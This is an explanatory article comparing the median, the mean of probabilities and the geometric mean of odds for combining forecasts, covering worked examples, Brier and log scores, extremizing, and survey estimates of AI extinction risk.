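# The median as a summary of many forecasts, and its trade-offs with means

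## How many forecasts become one number

Forecast aggregation combines several people's estimates of the same event into a single number. Forecasters rarely agree on how likely something is, but readers usually want one probability, so whoever publishes the forecasts has to choose a rule for combining them. The two familiar rules are the median, which is the middle forecast, and the mean, which is the ordinary average. People who study forecasting often use a third, the geometric mean of odds. These rules can give very different results for the same set of forecasts.

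The choice between median and mean matters for some widely quoted estimates of the risk from AI. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions) to forecast threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports what "the median superforecaster" predicted, which means the middle answer in the group, not the view of a particular person. The mean of the same answers is higher.

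A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how far apart the median and mean can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered a question about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Writers can therefore report the same answers as a risk of one in twenty or about one in six without making an arithmetic error, depending on whether they use the median or the mean.

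### Probability, odds and log-odds

A probability p runs from 0 (the event cannot happen) to 1 (it must). The odds express the same belief as a ratio, p/(1−p), which is the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and 50% to odds of 1 to 1. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here the natural logarithm. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it.

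| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |

A drop from 50% to 10% covers forty percentage points and a drop from 1% to 0.1% covers less than one, but the two drops are about equally long on the log-odds scale. Each further tenfold drop subtracts about 2.3, so the log-odds fall without limit as the probability approaches zero. The scale is symmetrical around 50%, so 90% is at +2.20 and 10% is at −2.20.

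One reason to use odds is Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. It multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on the strength of the evidence, which adds a fixed quantity to the log-odds. For example, if evidence is ten times as likely to appear when the event is coming as when it is not, it moves a forecaster who started at 0.1% to about 1%, and one who started at 10% to about 53%. Both revisions add the same amount to the log-odds, although the first is a rise of about 1 percentage point and the second a rise of about 43.

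### The median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds

The median is the middle forecast when all the forecasts are in order from lowest to highest. If the number of forecasts is even, the median is the average of the two middle ones.

The case for using the median as a group's estimate goes back to the English scientist Francis Galton. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) examined 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox in a competition at Plymouth and reported a median guess of 1,207 lb against a true weight of 1,198 lb. He argued that if the guessers voted, a majority would reject any other figure as too low or too high, whereas an average gives power to "cranks" in proportion "to their crankiness", a phrase his biographer quotes in *Statistical Investigations*. In *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to the worksheets and found small errors in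 the published figures. The median was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb, which was exactly the mean of the guesses.

The mean of probabilities is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For the geometric mean of odds, convert each forecast to odds, multiply all the odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = O / (1 + O)

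If one forecaster says 10% and another says 50%, their odds are 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of those odds is the square root of their product, or 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 30%.

Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging the log-odds and converting the average back, since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes the general method, which is to convert every forecast to a chosen scale, take the ordinary average there, and convert the result back. This gives the mean on the probability scale and the geometric mean of odds on the log-odds scale. The median does not fit this method. With an odd number of forecasts, the scale makes no difference to the median, because converting probabilities to odds or log-odds preserves their order. With an even number,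 it can matter. If the two middle forecasts are 1% and 10%, their average is 5.5% on the probability scale and 3.2% on the log-odds scale. The usual convention is to average the probabilities.

Some writers take the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, this gives 22.4% for the event happening and 67.1% for it not happening (from 90% and 50%). These add up to less than 100%, so they have to be rescaled, which raises the first to 25%, the same figure the odds give. Douven shows that the two methods always agree after this rescaling.

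Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% cause problems. A single 0% makes the product of the odds zero, so the aggregate is zero whatever the other forecasts are, unless one of them is 100%. In that case the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out. The paper also describes a wider family of rules that rescale the averaged log-odds. One of these, extremizing, multiplies the average by a factor above 1.

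### Five forecasters

Suppose five people forecast the same event and answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%.

The median is the third answer, 1%.

The mean is 61.11 divided by 5, or 12.2%. The two highest answers account for 60 of those 61.11 points, so the mean would still be 12% if the other three people had all said zero.

To find the geometric mean of odds, we average the log-odds. The five log-odds in the table above sum to −22.91, so their average is −4.58, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.0%. This is very close to the median because the five answers in this example happen to be almost evenly spaced on the log-odds scale.

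Now change one answer at a time, always from the same starting set.

| Change | Median | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to one in a billion | 1% | 12.2% | 0.1% |
| Highest answer rises from 50% to 99% | 1% | 22.0% | 2.5% |
| Middle answer rises from 1% to 3% | 3% | 12.6% | 1.3% |

When the lowest of five forecasters moves from one in ten thousand to one in a billion, the median doesn't change, because that forecast was already the lowest. The mean falls by two thousandths of a percentage point. The geometric mean of odds falls tenfold, because the forecaster's odds dropped by a factor of 100,000 and the fifth root of 100,000 is 10. In a group of a hundred, the same revision would lower the geometric mean of odds by only about 11%.

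When the highest forecast rises from 50% to 99%, the mean rises by almost ten points, a fifth of that change. The geometric mean of odds becomes two and a half times as large, and the median again does not change.

The median moves only in the last row, where it triples because the middle forecaster tripled their answer. The mean barely changes in that row, and the geometric mean of odds rises by about a quarter. If the middle forecaster had gone up to 30%, the median would have stopped at 10%, because the person at 10% would have become the middle one.

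*Ballot Box* (1907), a letter by Galton printed three weeks after the ox article, pointed out that leaving out one value shifts the median by only half a place in the order, whereas it may shift the mean of a small series a great deal. Half a place was a small change in value for Galton's guesses, which lay close together around the middle of the list, but it can be a large one when forecasts are as far apart as these five. If the 0.01% forecaster is removed from the starting set, the median becomes 5.5%, the average of 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of odds becomes 3.2% and the mean 15.3%, so the median changes the most in proportion.

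### When the three agree

With answers of 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%, the median is 30%, the geometric mean of odds is 33% and the mean is 36%. Few readers would act differently depending on which of these they saw, whereas in the starting set above the mean was twelve times the median.

The mean and the geometric mean of odds stay close in this range because log-odds change at a nearly constant rate with probability. Between 10% and 90%, one percentage point is worth 0.04 to 0.11 units of log-odds. At 1% it is worth about one unit, and at 0.01% the rate is about a hundred units per point. Once forecasts span several orders of magnitude, the mean of the probabilities depends almost entirely on the few highest forecasts, while on the log-odds scale a tenfold disagreement among the very low forecasts counts as much as one among the higher ones.

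The median agrees with the mean and the geometric mean of odds only if the forecasts are also spread fairly evenly around the middle. If three people say 10% and two say 90%, the median is 10%, the geometric mean of odds is 39% and the mean is 42%, even though every forecast lies between 10% and 90%. A group split into two camps will produce this kind of gap at any level of probability.

The survey figures show both situations. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a slightly altered version of the researchers' question by choosing from ranges. Before the event, their median was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%. When the median is near 50%, high and low answers can pull the mean about equally far. The AI researchers' median was 5%, so answers could fall much further above it than below it. Since the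 lower half answered between 0% and 5% and the overall mean was 16.2%, the upper half must have averaged between about 27% and 32%. The median doesn't reflect how high those answers were, and a reader given only the mean couldn't tell that half of the researchers answered 5% or less.

### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

Researchers compare aggregates on questions with known answers by measuring their error, most commonly with the Brier score, which comes from a paper on weather forecasts, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The five forecasters' median is 1% and their mean is 12.2%. If the event happens, the median scores (0.01 − 1)² = 0.980 and the mean scores 0.771. If it does not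 happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.015.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and again lower is better. If the event happens, the median scores −ln(0.01) = 4.6 and the mean 2.1. If it does not, the scores are 0.01 and 0.13. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. When an event happens, a forecast of 0.01% gets a Brier score of 0.9998, hardly worse than the 0.980 for a forecast of 1%, but its log score is 9.2, twice the 4.6 for 1%. A forecast of exactly zero for something that happens gets an infinite log score.

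Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a probability of 0.7 should happen (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Two Heads Are Better Than One*). Peng and colleagues note that better calibration does not guarantee a better Brier score. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance every morning is calibrated, but the forecast is little help in deciding whether to take an umbrella on a particular day.

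A single outcome is weak evidence of which aggregate was better, because the higher forecast always scores better if the event happens and the lower one if it does not. Comparing them requires averages over many questions, and even then the Brier and log scores can disagree. Suppose that events like the one in the example happen with some frequency q. The average Brier score of a forecast p is then (p − q)² + q(1 − q), so the forecast nearer to q does better. The median of 1% therefore beats the mean of 12.2% when q is below their midpoint, 6.6%. Under the log score, the median does better only when q is below 4.6%. If such events happen 5% of the time, the median has the better Brier score and the mean has the better log score.

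## What the median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds each keep and discard

The median is the number with the smallest total distance to the forecasts. For the five forecasters who answered 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, the distances from the median of 1% add up to about 60 percentage points, and the distances from the mean of 12.2% add up to about 76. Moving the aggregate up from 1% takes it further from three forecasts and closer to only two, so the total rises, and moving it down has the same effect. The mean minimizes the sum of the squared distances, which gives a distant forecast much more influence.

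### Strengths of the median

As long as fewer than half of the forecasters are careless or dishonest, the median stays within the range of the others' answers, though that range can be wide. Suppose five forecasts have a median of 1%, and the two highest are 10% and 50%. If the two highest forecasters switch to 100%, the median remains at 1%, but if the two lowest do so, it jumps to 50%. The guarantee is most useful when the careful, honest forecasters roughly agree. The mean has no such guarantee. If one forecaster in a hundred answers 100%, this adds at most one percentage point to the mean. That hardly matters when the group is near 50%, but if everyone else says 0.01%, it raises the mean about a hundredfold.

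The median also works when some answers are exactly zero, whereas a single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero. To use the geometric mean anyway, analysts have to replace each zero with a small number, and the result then depends on the number they pick.

The median of an odd number of forecasts is the same forecast on any scale, including when yearly chances are converted to chances over longer periods. This is useful for long-range risks, which some people state per year and others per decade or century. Suppose three forecasters put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1%, 5% and 30%, and each treats it as constant. Over ten years these become 9.6%, 40.1% and 97.2%. An analyst gets a ten-year median of 40.1% whether they take the median before or after converting.

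| Ten-year probability | Combine, then convert | Convert, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Mean of probabilities | 72.1% | 49.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 44.7% | 57.4% |

Forecasters also have less to gain from exaggerating when the publisher uses the median. Suppose the 50% forecaster wants the published figure to be as close to 50% as possible. Under the mean, answering 100% instead raises the figure from 12.2% to 22.2%. Under the median, the forecaster can only lower the figure, by answering less than 1%. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), Freeman, Pennock and colleagues reject the mean for this reason when voters divide up a public budget. They build on a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin, which assumes that each person has a favorite value and likes the result less the further it is from that value. If a continuous rule treats everyone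 alike and nobody can gain by misreporting, it must be a median of the reports, possibly with some fixed extra values added to the list.

Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, extend this to experts who give probabilities for outcomes on an ordered scale, such as the strength of an earthquake. The usual way to keep experts honest is to pay them for accuracy, but Laraki and Varloot are interested in events too distant or too catastrophic for this to work, which would include human extinction.

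### Costs of the median

The median ignores how far the other forecasts lie from the middle, and sometimes the people far from the middle know something the others don't. Two comments under Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online post in favor of the mean, use the same ten forecasts to show that you can't tell from the numbers alone whether this is so. Nine people give an event a chance of 1 in 100 million, and a tenth gives it 1 in 10. In the first comment, the event is winning a lottery with random numbers, and the tenth person is wrong. The median is right, and the mean, about 1 in 100, is far too high. In the second, the event is catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people work out how rarely a sequence of that length would occur by chance, while the tenth looks it up in a database and finds it in every known variant of the virus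 that causes COVID-19. Here the median is too low by a factor of ten million and the mean by a factor of ten. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million in both cases, so in the second it does little better than the median.

Even when nobody has special knowledge, the median uses less of the data. If forecasters' log-odds follow a bell curve centered on the right value, the median of a large group needs about 57% more forecasters to be as precise as the mean of their log-odds. The median can also be unstable in a divided group. If 100 people say 100% and 99 say 0%, the median is 100%, but it falls to 0% if one person switches from 100% to 0%.

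A different kind of problem appears when forecasters spread their probability over several outcomes, exactly one of which must happen.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Forecaster 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Forecaster 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean of probabilities | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
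| Geometric mean of odds | 26.8% | 26.8% | 26.8% | 80.5% |

Each forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 30%. The forecasters' probabilities for "A or B" would be 90%, 90% and 20%, so the median would be 90%, even though the medians for A and B are only 10% each. Yes/no questions don't have this problem, because the medians for "yes" and "no" always add up to 100%. Multiplying medians along a chain of premises, as some estimates of AI risk do, can go wrong in a related way.

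The simplest repair is to rescale the medians so that they add up to 100%. Freeman and colleagues instead add extra values to the list for each outcome and raise them until the medians add up to 100%. The final extra values therefore depend on the reports, but Freeman and colleagues prove that the method still protects against exaggeration. For outcomes with a natural order, Laraki and Varloot take the median of the probabilities that the outcome is at or below each level. In the table, if A, B and C were mild, moderate and severe, the median for "mild" would be 10% and for "moderate or less" 90%, leaving 10%, 80% and 10% for the three levels. These add up to 100%, but the 80% for B comes entirely from its place in the middle, so the method makes no sense for outcomes without an order.

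### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because it has a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose a group has combined its forecasts and then learns something new, and everyone agrees on how strong the evidence is. The group can update its combined forecast, or the members can update their own forecasts and combine them again. A rule is externally Bayesian if both methods give the same number. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) credit this definition to Madansky in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*.

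The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after they are combined, while the mean can give different results. Suppose two experts forecast 10% and 50%, so the geometric mean of their odds is 1/3, or 25%. New evidence is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, so it triples everyone's odds. Updating the combined forecast raises its odds from 1/3 to 1, or 50%. Updating the experts first moves them to 25% and 75%, and the geometric mean of those odds is also 1. The mean of the original forecasts is 30%, which the evidence raises to 56.25%, but the mean of the two updated forecasts is 50%.

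Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* proves that, under certain conditions, geometric pooling is the only externally Bayesian rule. Geometric pooling extends the geometric mean of odds to any number of outcomes by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The conditions matter because the median is also externally Bayesian on a single yes/no question with an odd number of forecasters, since multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor leaves the same person in the middle. External Bayesianity is therefore an argument against the mean, but on such questions it gives no reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds to the median.

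Mennen thinks the property is undesirable. The expert at 50% thought the new evidence more likely to appear than the expert at 10% did, by a ratio of 5 to 3, so its arrival is a reason to trust the first expert more. If we reweight them 5 to 3, the mean of the updated forecasts is 56.25%, the same as if we had updated the original mean. So the mean is consistent if the weights change with the evidence, and keeping the weights equal ignores what the evidence revealed about the experts. Sevilla agreed that evidence about the experts should change their weights, but answered that combining their forecasts provides no such evidence. Mennen responded that the new evidence itself provides it, and the calculation supports this. The dispute matters most for groups that keep forecasting as news comes in, since a one-time survey has no updated forecasts to combine.

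Sevilla's other argument is that the mean barely changes when a very low forecast gets even lower. If an outsider says 10% and a well-informed insider says 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 5%, and it is still about 5% if the insider says 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. Neyman and Roughgarden argue in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* that this sensitivity makes sense if the forecasters are calibrated. A calibrated expert needs strong evidence to say 0.1%, whereas one who says 50% has no evidence either way. For those two forecasts, the geometric mean of odds is about 3% and the mean is about 25%.

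That argument depends mostly on calibration. Log-odds have no lower limit, so, as Mennen points out, one unreliable source can lower their average by any amount. Sevilla accepts that badly calibrated outliers are a problem and suggests removing them or, if that isn't possible, using something like the median.

Mennen also objects that probabilities pooled with the geometric mean of odds may not add up to 100%. In the post's example, three experts give (50, 25, 25), (25, 50, 25) and (25, 25, 50) per cent to outcomes A, B and C, and the method gives each outcome 32.5%. Rescaling fixes the total, but it raises A to 33.3% only because someone also asked about B and C. Sevilla at first counted the example against the method but later withdrew the concession, arguing that merging outcomes is not a natural operation in Bayesian reasoning. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* illustrates this with the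 origin of COVID-19. Researchers may have judged how well the evidence fits a laboratory accident, a natural origin and a bioweapon, but they still can't give everyone a single figure for how strongly it favors "a laboratory", because that depends on how likely each reader thought an accident and a bioweapon were beforehand. This explains well why the sums fail, but published probabilities for A, B and C still need to add up to 100%.

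### The case for the mean

The mean is exactly right when one forecaster's model is correct, the others add nothing, and you have no idea which is which. Each forecast then has the same chance of being the correct one, so the probability of the event is their average. Sevilla accepts this and recommends the mean for combining models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. The same reasoning applies to the ten-year table. If one of the three yearly rates is correct and you have no idea which, the entry to use is 49.0%, the mean of the converted figures. The 72.1% figure is too high because each year without a disaster is evidence for the lower rates.

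The philosopher Toby Ord defends the mean as a guide to decisions. In one of his examples, you choose between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 500 or nothing. One expert puts the probability of winning at 10% and another at 0.1%. The mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1%, which makes it worth about 5. Ord thinks you should take the gamble. If the second expert instead says one in a billion, using the geometric mean of odds would mean refusing the gamble even if the prize were a thousand times larger, which he finds crazy when one of your two experts says 10%.

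Two forecasts have the same median and mean, so Ord's example doesn't test the median, but the example with five forecasters does. The gamble is worth 5 at their median probability of 1% and about 61 at their mean, so only someone who follows the mean would give up the sure 10 to take it. The mean suits this decision because the gamble's value is proportional to the probability, so averaging the probabilities gives the same result as averaging the five forecasters' own valuations of 0.05, 0.5, 5, 50 and 250.

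Ord himself shows that other quantities need other averages. In his example, two experts put the yearly chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, and the decision depends on how long the institution will last. The mean probability of 5.05% implies about 20 years, and the geometric mean of odds implies nearly 100. Ord prefers to average the two expected lifespans, 10 and 1,000 years, which gives 505 years.

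Ord also imagines two surveyors who put the chance that your holiday rental collapses tonight at 50% and 0.00000000001%. The geometric mean of odds makes the building look safe, but Ord thinks you shouldn't stay there. One critic replied that calibrated forecasters would almost never disagree by that much, and that a surveyor willing to bet heavily on the tiny figure would deserve a lot of weight. Ord answered that scientific experts often run a calculation, get a tiny number and report it without allowing for the model being wrong. Whether to accept the geometric mean in such cases therefore depends on whether the low forecasts reflect knowledge or overconfidence.

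### Scoring rules and their matching averages

Choosing between the mean and the geometric mean of odds corresponds to choosing between the Brier score and the log score. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) consider someone who has to submit a forecast and doesn't know which expert to trust. They ask which single number guarantees the largest improvement over copying a randomly chosen expert, whatever happens. For experts at 10% and 50%, the penalties are as follows.

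| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert, on average | 0.530 | 0.130 | 1.498 | 0.399 |
| 30% (mean) | 0.490 | 0.090 | 1.204 | 0.357 |
| 25% (geometric mean of odds) | 0.563 | 0.063 | 1.386 | 0.288 |

Under the Brier score, 30% improves on the random expert by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees as much. Under the log score, the best choice is 25%, which gains 0.111 either way. For the two gains to be equal, the gap between the forecast's penalty if the event happens and its penalty if it does not must equal the experts' average gap. For the Brier score that gap is 1 − 2p, so matching the average means averaging the probabilities. For the log score it is minus the log-odds, so matching the average means averaging the log-odds.

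The median has no such guarantee, and with the five forecasters it can do worse than one of them picked at random. If the event happens, the median's Brier score is 0.98, while a random forecaster's averages 0.81. If the event does not happen, the median's score is better than the random forecaster's average by 0.05. The mean's score is better than that average by 0.04 in both cases.

The mean guarantees a gain over a random expert under the Brier score, but it may not be the most accurate method on real questions, so someone scored by that rule need not use it. Neyman and Roughgarden treat the choice of scoring rule as a value judgment about which differences matter. A reader who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which barely affects the Brier score, has a reason to average log-odds.

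### When forecasters have separate evidence

All three aggregates lie between the lowest and the highest forecast. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) defines a mean, in a broad sense that includes the median, as any aggregate with this property. But the right answer can lie outside that range. In Ord's example, three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither of them can hold the king, so the third player is certain to win, yet all three aggregates give 50%.

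Geometric pooling sometimes recovers what the group knows between them. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* describes two people who start with the same probabilities for two coin tosses. One learns that the first toss landed heads and the other that the second landed tails. If they pool their probabilities for the four possible sequences geometrically, heads-then-tails gets 100%, because at least one of them has ruled out each of the others. The mean gives it only a third. However, people who can report a probability for every sequence might as well tell each other what they saw. When they pool opinions about the coin's bias instead, geometric pooling loses much of the evidence. If one has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other 30 in a different 100, the pooled opinion is the same as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, although they saw 200 tosses between them.

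Mennen's post gives an example with ordinary forecasts, in which two experts start at 50%, gather independent evidence and both end up at 25%. Each has found 3 to 1 evidence against the event, or 9 to 1 together, so the combined forecast should be 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, the same reasoning would give 50%.

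## Which aggregate has been more accurate, and when extremizing helps

On questions with known answers, the geometric mean of odds has usually scored a little better than the median, and the median a little better than the mean. The gaps are small, and other choices, such as whether to drop old forecasts, have often made a bigger difference.

### Tests on human forecasts

Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared the median, the mean, and the geometric mean of odds on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the other two, and an extremized version did better still. In an older experiment, Seaver (1978) had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions, and the mean and the geometric mean of odds performed about equally well. But all the individual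 answers in that experiment were between 5% and 95%, where the two rules rarely differ by much.

In 2021 an analyst writing as Simon M compared the rules on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The typical question had 78 forecasters. Simon M tested each rule first with everyone weighted equally and then with more weight on people who had updated recently, and later repeated the weighted version on the 330 most recent questions. Each cell gives the Brier score, with the log score in brackets.

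| | All questions, equal weights | All questions, recency weights | 330 most recent, recency weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 (0.409) | 0.116 (0.370) | 0.090 (0.290) |
| Median | 0.134 (0.417) | 0.121 (0.380) | 0.091 (0.294) |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 (0.438) | 0.122 (0.392) | 0.094 (0.310) |

The rules rank in the same order in every column, but recency weights matter more than the choice of rule, since the worst rule with them beats the best rule without them. On the most recent questions, the Brier scores of the median and the geometric mean of odds are only 0.001 apart. Simon M gave no error margins, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

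One result from the same test shows why it is risky to pick whichever rule scores best. The geometric mean of the raw probabilities, without the usual rescaling, beat the best rule in the table on the full set of questions, with a weighted Brier score of 0.114 against 0.116. Metaculus users tended to overestimate how often the answer would be yes, and leaving out the rescaling pulls every aggregate toward no. When Sevilla reversed all the questions, so that yes became no, the method did much worse. In a later rerun, it no longer led on the original questions either.

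The median also did well in a more recent analysis of older data. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The median of the first thirty forecasts on each question was generally more accurate than the mean. Keeping only the ten or twenty most promising forecasts, ranked for example by the forecaster's past accuracy or the quality of the written explanation, improved the mean more easily than the median. Some of the weak forecasts this removed had already had little influence on the median.

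The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts from many research teams. It began in 2020 by averaging them but switched to the median that July because an occasional bad forecast from one team could distort the mean, as Ray and colleagues (2022) describe in *Comparing Trained and Untrained Probabilistic Ensemble Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths in the United States*. The Hub forecast counts of cases and deaths, which have no fixed upper limit, so a single error could distort the mean more than it could distort an average of probabilities.

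### Why a group should be more confident than its average

Extremizing multiplies the log-odds of an aggregate by a factor d greater than 1, which is the same as raising its odds to the power d:

O′ = O^d

Multiplying an aggregate's log-odds by 1.5 moves 70% to 78% and 30% to 22%. An aggregate of 50% does not change, because its log-odds are zero.

The main argument for extremizing is that forecasters often hold different pieces of evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a toss land heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster gives a probability of 2/3 that it was the one drawn. If they watched the same toss, 2/3 is also the right answer for the group. If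 they watched different tosses, the evidence doubles the odds twice, from 1:1 to 4:1, and the right answer is 4/5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so you can't choose the right aggregate without knowing how much the evidence overlaps.

The version with separate tosses also shows how the average of calibrated forecasts can be underconfident, or too close to 50%. A forecaster who sees tails knows that the coin is fair and gives a 0% chance that it is two-headed. When both forecasters see heads, their mean is 67%, but the coin is two-headed 80% of the time. When one sees heads and the other tails, their mean is 33%, but the coin is never two-headed.

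Satopää and colleagues turn this into a general model. An event happens if the favorable pieces in a pool of many small pieces of information outweigh the unfavorable ones, and each forecaster sees only part of the pool. If they all see the same part, their average needs no correction. If their information differs, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt. The model implies more extremizing for large and varied groups of experts, and less for people who work together, share sources or face a very difficult question.

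In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron and colleagues (2014) give another reason to extremize, which is that the probability scale is bounded. Someone who ought to say 99% can err upward by at most one point but downward by many, so random errors pull the mean toward 50%. This mainly affects the mean, because the median is less sensitive to a few large errors and log-odds have no upper limit.

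### How large a factor?

Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that the best extremizing factor for their 69 questions lay between 1.16 and 3.92. This range is wide, and they could find it only once they knew the answers.

Simon M tried extremizing Metaculus forecasts by a factor of 2.5. With recency weights, the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds improved slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but its log score worsened from 0.370 to 0.386. You would expect this if the factor were too large, because the log score penalizes confident errors more than the Brier score does. Sevilla then tried a factor of 1.5 on recent questions, and the extremized forecast outperformed the other methods.

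Simon M was not persuaded, because some extremizing factor will always improve a group's past forecasts unless the group is perfectly calibrated, and because Metaculus had changed. By the site's own measure, its forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterward. Forecasters there can also see each other's numbers, so their average may already include much of what each of them knows. Sevilla replied that a community's confidence probably changes slowly, and gave about a 70% chance that a factor fitted to the last 100 questions would help on the next 100. Simon M tested that method on past questions and found it almost indistinguishable from the unextremized forecast over the latest 200 or so.

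Taking the factor from theory avoids fitting it to past answers. Neyman and Roughgarden derived one in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) by finding the factor that performs best in the worst case. It is 1.29 for two forecasters and approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73, as the group grows. They assumed that each additional forecaster contributes less new information than the one before. They worked with estimates of quantities, so using their factor on log-odds, as Sevilla did, goes beyond what they proved. Neyman thought the factor should ultimately come from data.

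Sevilla tested this factor on 899 Metaculus questions, along with factors chosen in hindsight. All the rows below use recency weights.

| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean, extremized by 1.6 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
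| Geometric mean of odds, factor from theory | 0.111 | 0.351 |

The table also helps to explain why the geometric mean of odds had scored better than the mean. Mennen had pointed out that it usually gives more extreme answers, which helps when forecasters are underconfident. Once Sevilla extremized both, the gap in Brier scores shrank from 0.006 to 0.001. So most of the advantage on these questions seems to come from the extra confidence. A small advantage remains under the log score, which may be due to averaging on the log-odds scale. Nobody in this exchange reported a score for an extremized median.

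### Extremizing away from what?

Multiplying log-odds by a factor above 1 moves an aggregate away from 50%, which makes sense only if the forecasters would have started at 50% without their evidence. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a group's average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, and if each has some evidence that the others lack, the combined forecast should be above 30%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 instead lowers it to 22%, almost back to the usual 20%.

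The remedy is to measure the distance from the reference point. If L is the average of the log-odds and L₀ is the log-odds of the usual frequency, the extremized log-odds are

L′ = L₀ + d × (L − L₀)

For the rain forecast, L₀ is −1.39 and L is −0.85. Multiplying the difference by 1.5 raises it from 0.54 to 0.81, which gives log-odds of −0.58, or a probability of 36%.

Ord's card game needs this correction too. Both players say that the third has a 50% chance of holding the winning king, and no factor can move an aggregate of 50% away from 50%. But before anyone looked at a card, the third player's chance was 1/3. Extremizing away from 1/3 by a factor of 1.5 gives 59%, which is closer to the correct 100% but still far from it. Neyman and Roughgarden's assumption fails here because the second answer adds more than the first. The first raises the third player's chance from 1/3 to 1/2, and the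 second raises it from 1/2 to certainty.

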